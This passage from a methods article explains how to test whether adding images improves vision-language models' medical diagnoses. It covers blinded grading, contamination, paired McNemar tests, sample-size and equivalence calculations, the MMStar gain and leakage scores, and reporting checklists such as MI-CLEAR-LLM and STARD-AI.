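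Shuffling the answers hides less from graders when models explain their reasoning. If a reply begins by describing a photograph, the grader can tell that the model was given one, so it is safer to extract the diagnoses and grade only those. Researchers who use an AI model as the grader should check its grades against those of human graders who also don't know which answers were given with a picture. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports a check of this kind for both of its AI judges.

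### New cases and repeated runs

Recent cases protect against contamination only if there are enough of them. In the 2024 version of their study, Buckley and colleagues tested GPT-4V Turbo on 35 quiz cases published after its training data ended. They searched online and found no sign that the texts or images had appeared earlier. The model got 89% of these cases right, compared with 79% of the 273 cases published from 2018 up to the cutoff. But the confidence interval around the 89% ran from 73% to 97%, so a modest effect of memorisation could have gone unnoticed, and 35 cases are far too few to measure how the gain from adding images changed.

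Unpublished cases are the main alternative. Zhang and colleagues used a private teaching atlas for part of their pathology test, and Khoramfar and colleagues used scans from four hospitals. Asadi and colleagues want the field to move towards private or regularly updated tests, because developers collect data from across the web and eventually take in the public tests. But outsiders can't check private cases for leaked findings or wrong answers, and researchers found many of the faults in the published experiments only because the cases or detailed results were public. A hospital could keep its cases private until it has finished testing, then release them and collect new ones.

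A single answer per case is an unreliable measurement. Khoramfar and colleagues set the models' randomness to its minimum and changed only how they presented each case. Reversing the order of the slices changed GPT-5.4's answer for 5.6% of patients on one type of scan and 14.4% on the other. Swapping the order of the two diseases in the prompt changed 67.8% of MedGemma's answers on the second type.

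These changes don't always cancel out. The researchers report that reversing the slices on the second type of scan turned 10 of GPT-5.4's wrong answers right and 3 of its right answers wrong, so its accuracy rose by almost 8 points even though the images were the same. That could be luck (p = 0.09), but somebody who saw the same rise after adding an image might well have reported it as a promising gain.

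Researchers can run each case several times in both arms, with the answer options or slices in different orders. They should then average the results for each case and analyse those averages. Ten answers to each of 100 cases are still evidence about only 100 patients, and a test that treats them as 1,000 separate cases will produce significant differences far too easily.

### Testing the disagreements

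In the invented example of 100 patients, adding the photograph corrected 15 wrong diagnoses and made 5 right ones wrong, raising accuracy from 65% to 75%. McNemar's test uses only those 20 cases, because the other 80 had the same result in both arms and can't show which arm is better.

If the photograph made no real difference, each of the 20 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test asks how often 20 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 5, in either direction:

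$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{20}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{2 \times 21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.04$$

That is below the usual threshold of 0.05. An unpaired test would treat 75 out of 100 and 65 out of 100 as results from 200 different patients, which gives a p-value of about 0.12. It allows for the possibility that one group had easier patients, which can't happen here because both arms had the same patients.

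The confidence intervals differ in the same way. The paired interval for the 10-point gain runs from about 1.5 to 18.5 points, and the unpaired one from about −2.6 to 22.6.

Zhou and colleagues used unpaired tests on their 200 quiz cases. Qwen 3 got 154 cases right without pictures and 138 with them, and they report p = 0.07 for this drop before correcting for multiple comparisons. If 16 answers changed from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, a paired test would give p of about 0.00003. If all 46 of the text-only errors were corrected and 62 other answers became wrong, it would give about 0.15. Readers can't tell where the paired p-value lies between these extremes without knowing how many answers changed in each direction. Nakao and colleagues published all four cells of their table, so anybody can redo their test.

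### How many cases to collect

The number of cases needed depends on the size of the gain and on how often the arms disagree. If g is the gain and d the share of cases in disagreement, both written as fractions, then an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual threshold needs roughly

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - g^2}\right)^2}{g^2}$$

The table applies this formula to a few combinations.

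| Cases in disagreement | Gain of 1.5 points | Gain of 5 points | Gain of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,740 | 155 | impossible |
| 10% | 3,490 | 310 | 76 |
| 20% | 6,970 | 630 | 155 |

(The gain can't be larger than the share of cases in disagreement, which is why one cell has no number.)

If results with and without the image disagree on 10% of cases, a paired comparison needs about 310 cases to detect a 5-point gain in accuracy and about 3,500 to detect a 1.5-point gain. An unpaired experiment would need far more, with about 1,250 patients in each arm to distinguish 70% accuracy from 75%.

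Zhou and colleagues tested 200 cases and found that adding pictures raised two models' scores by 1.5 points each. Even if the pictures never turned a right answer into a wrong one, the study would have needed about 520 cases for a good chance of detecting a gain that small. If adding the picture changed whether the answer was right in 10% of cases, it would have needed about 3,500, which is more than the *New England Journal of Medicine* has ever published in its weekly quiz.

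The disagreement rate is hard to predict, so a small pilot run helps. The pilot should run each case more than once, since random changes in the answers raise the disagreement rate without raising the gain. Averaging over several runs can therefore reduce the number of patients a study needs.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no gain"

A non-significant result can mean that there was no gain or that there were too few cases to detect one. For o4-mini-high, Zhou and colleagues report an adjusted p of 1.00 for the comparison between the text-only and combined arms. The adjustment multiplies the original p-value by the number of comparisons and caps the result at 1, so a value of 1.00 doesn't prove that the pictures did nothing. The unadjusted p-value from an unpaired test is about 0.55, which is compatible with either no gain or a gain of several points.

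Nakao and colleagues concluded from a non-significant result (p = 0.36) that GPT-4V couldn't effectively interpret medical images. The confidence interval is more informative than the p-value here. GPT-4V scored 4.6 percentage points lower with the images, and the paired 95% interval runs from a loss of about 12.5 points to a gain of about 3.2, so a large gain on these questions is unlikely. But this doesn't show that GPT-4V couldn't read the images, because it already answered 72% of the questions correctly from the text, and the interval only measures how much the images changed its exam score.

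To show that an image makes no important difference, researchers need an equivalence margin. Before the experiment, they choose the smallest gain or loss that would matter, say 5 points. Afterwards, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gain. If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points, they can conclude that any effect is too small to matter. (The 90% interval corresponds to two tests at the 5% level, one for a gain above the margin and one for a loss below it.)

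For the Japanese questions, the 90% interval runs from about −11.2 to +2.0 points. With a 5-point margin, the experiment rules out an important gain but not an important loss, so it doesn't establish equivalence.

If the image truly makes no difference to overall accuracy, and the results with and without it disagree on 10% of cases, an experiment needs about 340 cases for an 80% chance of showing that the two accuracies are within 5 percentage points of each other. Narrowing the margin to 3 points raises that to about 950 cases.

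The margin should also depend on the headroom, which is the share of cases the model gets wrong without the pictures. For o4-mini-high, that is only 7.5%. If the pictures corrected 9 of its answers and spoiled 6, which would fit its published scores, the 90% interval would run from about −1.7 to +4.7 points, just inside a 5-point margin. Pictures that removed almost two thirds of the model's errors would therefore still count as making no important difference. A margin of one fifth of the headroom, or 1.5 points for o4-mini-high, would be more sensible. With 10% of cases in disagreement, however, the experiment would then need about 3,800 cases, so it would be easier to choose cases that the model gets wrong more often.

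### The MMStar scores

Two scores from the MMStar paper are early attempts to separate what a model gets from images from what it gets elsewhere. Let S_v be a vision-language model's score with the images, S_wv its score without them, and S_t the score of the text-only language model that its developers built it from. The multimodal gain and multimodal leakage are

$$MG = S_v - S_{wv}$$

$$ML = \max(0,\ S_{wv} - S_t)$$

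Multimodal gain is the same as image gain. Multimodal leakage is meant to detect test questions that entered a model's training data along with their images. It measures how much better a vision-language model scores without the images than its text-only base model. If it scores higher, the questions may have been in its multimodal training data. On MMMU, a test of college subjects, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% without images and its base model scored 25.7%, a leakage of 17.9 points.

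Training on images can also teach a model to follow the multiple-choice format or to refuse less often. When the prompt included two solved examples, the same base model scored 35.1% on MMMU, which would cut the leakage to 8.5 points.

The problem is clearer with Monkey-Chat, which has the paper's highest leakage on MMStar, at 17.6 points. Subtracting its gain from its score with images gives a score of 24.8% without them, almost the same as the 24.6% expected by chance. Its base model scored 7.2%, far below chance. The leakage figure therefore compares a model that seems to have guessed with one that did worse than guessing, and it is not evidence that Monkey-Chat had seen the questions.

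The gain has a similar weakness, because scoring below chance without images inflates it. GPT-4V's gain of 43.6 points at high resolution is the largest on MMStar, but its score without images was only 13.5%. Its score with images is 32.5 points above chance. Replacing below-chance scores with the chance level would fix most of this. Allowing leakage to be negative would also help, because when it is cut off at zero, random variation can only raise a model's average leakage.

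Later, Asadi and colleagues calculated a mirage score by dividing the two accuracies instead of subtracting them. Lotfinia and colleagues, also writing later, swapped the image for another instead of removing it, so that a model's refusal to answer without an image couldn't affect the result.

*What are you looking at?* instead estimates how much each input contributes to a model's output. In one model that classified chest X-rays with their reports, the image contributed 18% and the text 82%. But that model's area under the ROC curve was 0.927, while the same language model had reached 0.941 from the reports alone. The image influenced the output but didn't improve the result, so a contribution score can't replace a comparison arm without the image.

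### Whether to drop questions that text can answer

The MMStar researchers also tried to remove questions that don't need an image. They gave 22,401 questions to eight language models without the images and kept those that no more than two models got right. This left 11,607 questions, from which people chose 1,500. A filter like this makes sense for testing how well a model reads images, since a question that most models can answer from the text is a poor test of that skill.

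Like B-Clean, the filter removes some good questions because models guess the answers correctly (about 32% if eight models guessed among four options). It can also push the scores of the models used for filtering below chance. These models included GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers treated as GPT-4V's base model, and this may partly explain GPT-4V's low score without images.

Filtering also makes the gain from images larger. GPT-4V gained an average of 24.8 points on the six original tests. On MMStar, it gained 32.6 points at low resolution and 43.6 at high resolution. The larger gain is not a good estimate of the gain in a clinic, where many patients can be diagnosed from their histories alone.

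Testing a model with and without images on all cases, sorted beforehand by whether the image matters, measures both the overall gain in accuracy and the gain where the image matters. Suppose the image matters for a quarter of a hospital's patients, adding 40 percentage points to the model's accuracy for them and nothing for the rest. The overall gain is then 10 points. The hospital needs the overall gain to decide whether collecting images is worth the cost, while the developers need the 40-point gain to know how well the model reads images. Testing only the cases where the image matters would miss the overall gain.

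Experts are better suited than models to do the sorting, as Pokrywka and colleagues did for the Polish examination questions. Khoramfar and colleagues checked a similar judgement by removing every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it, then giving 30 of the remaining scans to a neuroradiologist who didn't know the diagnoses. The neuroradiologist answered "unsure" for all 30. Doctors could check written histories the same way, by trying to diagnose the cases from the text before anyone runs a model.

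It is usually better to keep the questions that can be answered from text alone and report results with and without the image, showing the image-dependent cases separately. Dropping the text-answerable questions is reasonable if the test is meant only to compare how well models read images, as long as the models being compared didn't do the filtering.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

Several checklists cover what studies of medical AI should report. One of the shortest, MI-CLEAR-LLM (2024), is for studies of language models' accuracy in healthcare. It lists the model's exact version, the test dates, whether the model had web access, the full prompts, how many times the researchers ran each one, and whether the test cases were available online. Zhou and colleagues did not report whether web search was on, which makes o4-mini-high's score of 91.5% from pictures alone much harder to interpret.

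STARD, an older checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, covers whether the people reading a test had the patient's clinical information, whether they knew the correct diagnosis, and how the researchers chose the sample size. STARD-AI extended it to AI systems in 2025. TRIPOD-LLM, from the same year, applies to a wider range of medical studies that use language models.

These are checklists for reporting, so a study can follow one and still lack the arm it needs. Mikhail and colleagues followed STROBE, a checklist for observational studies, and described their three arms clearly enough to show that none had the history alone. A journal editor who wants to know what the images added would have to ask for that arm separately, along with how many diagnoses changed from wrong to right with the images and how many changed from right to wrong.
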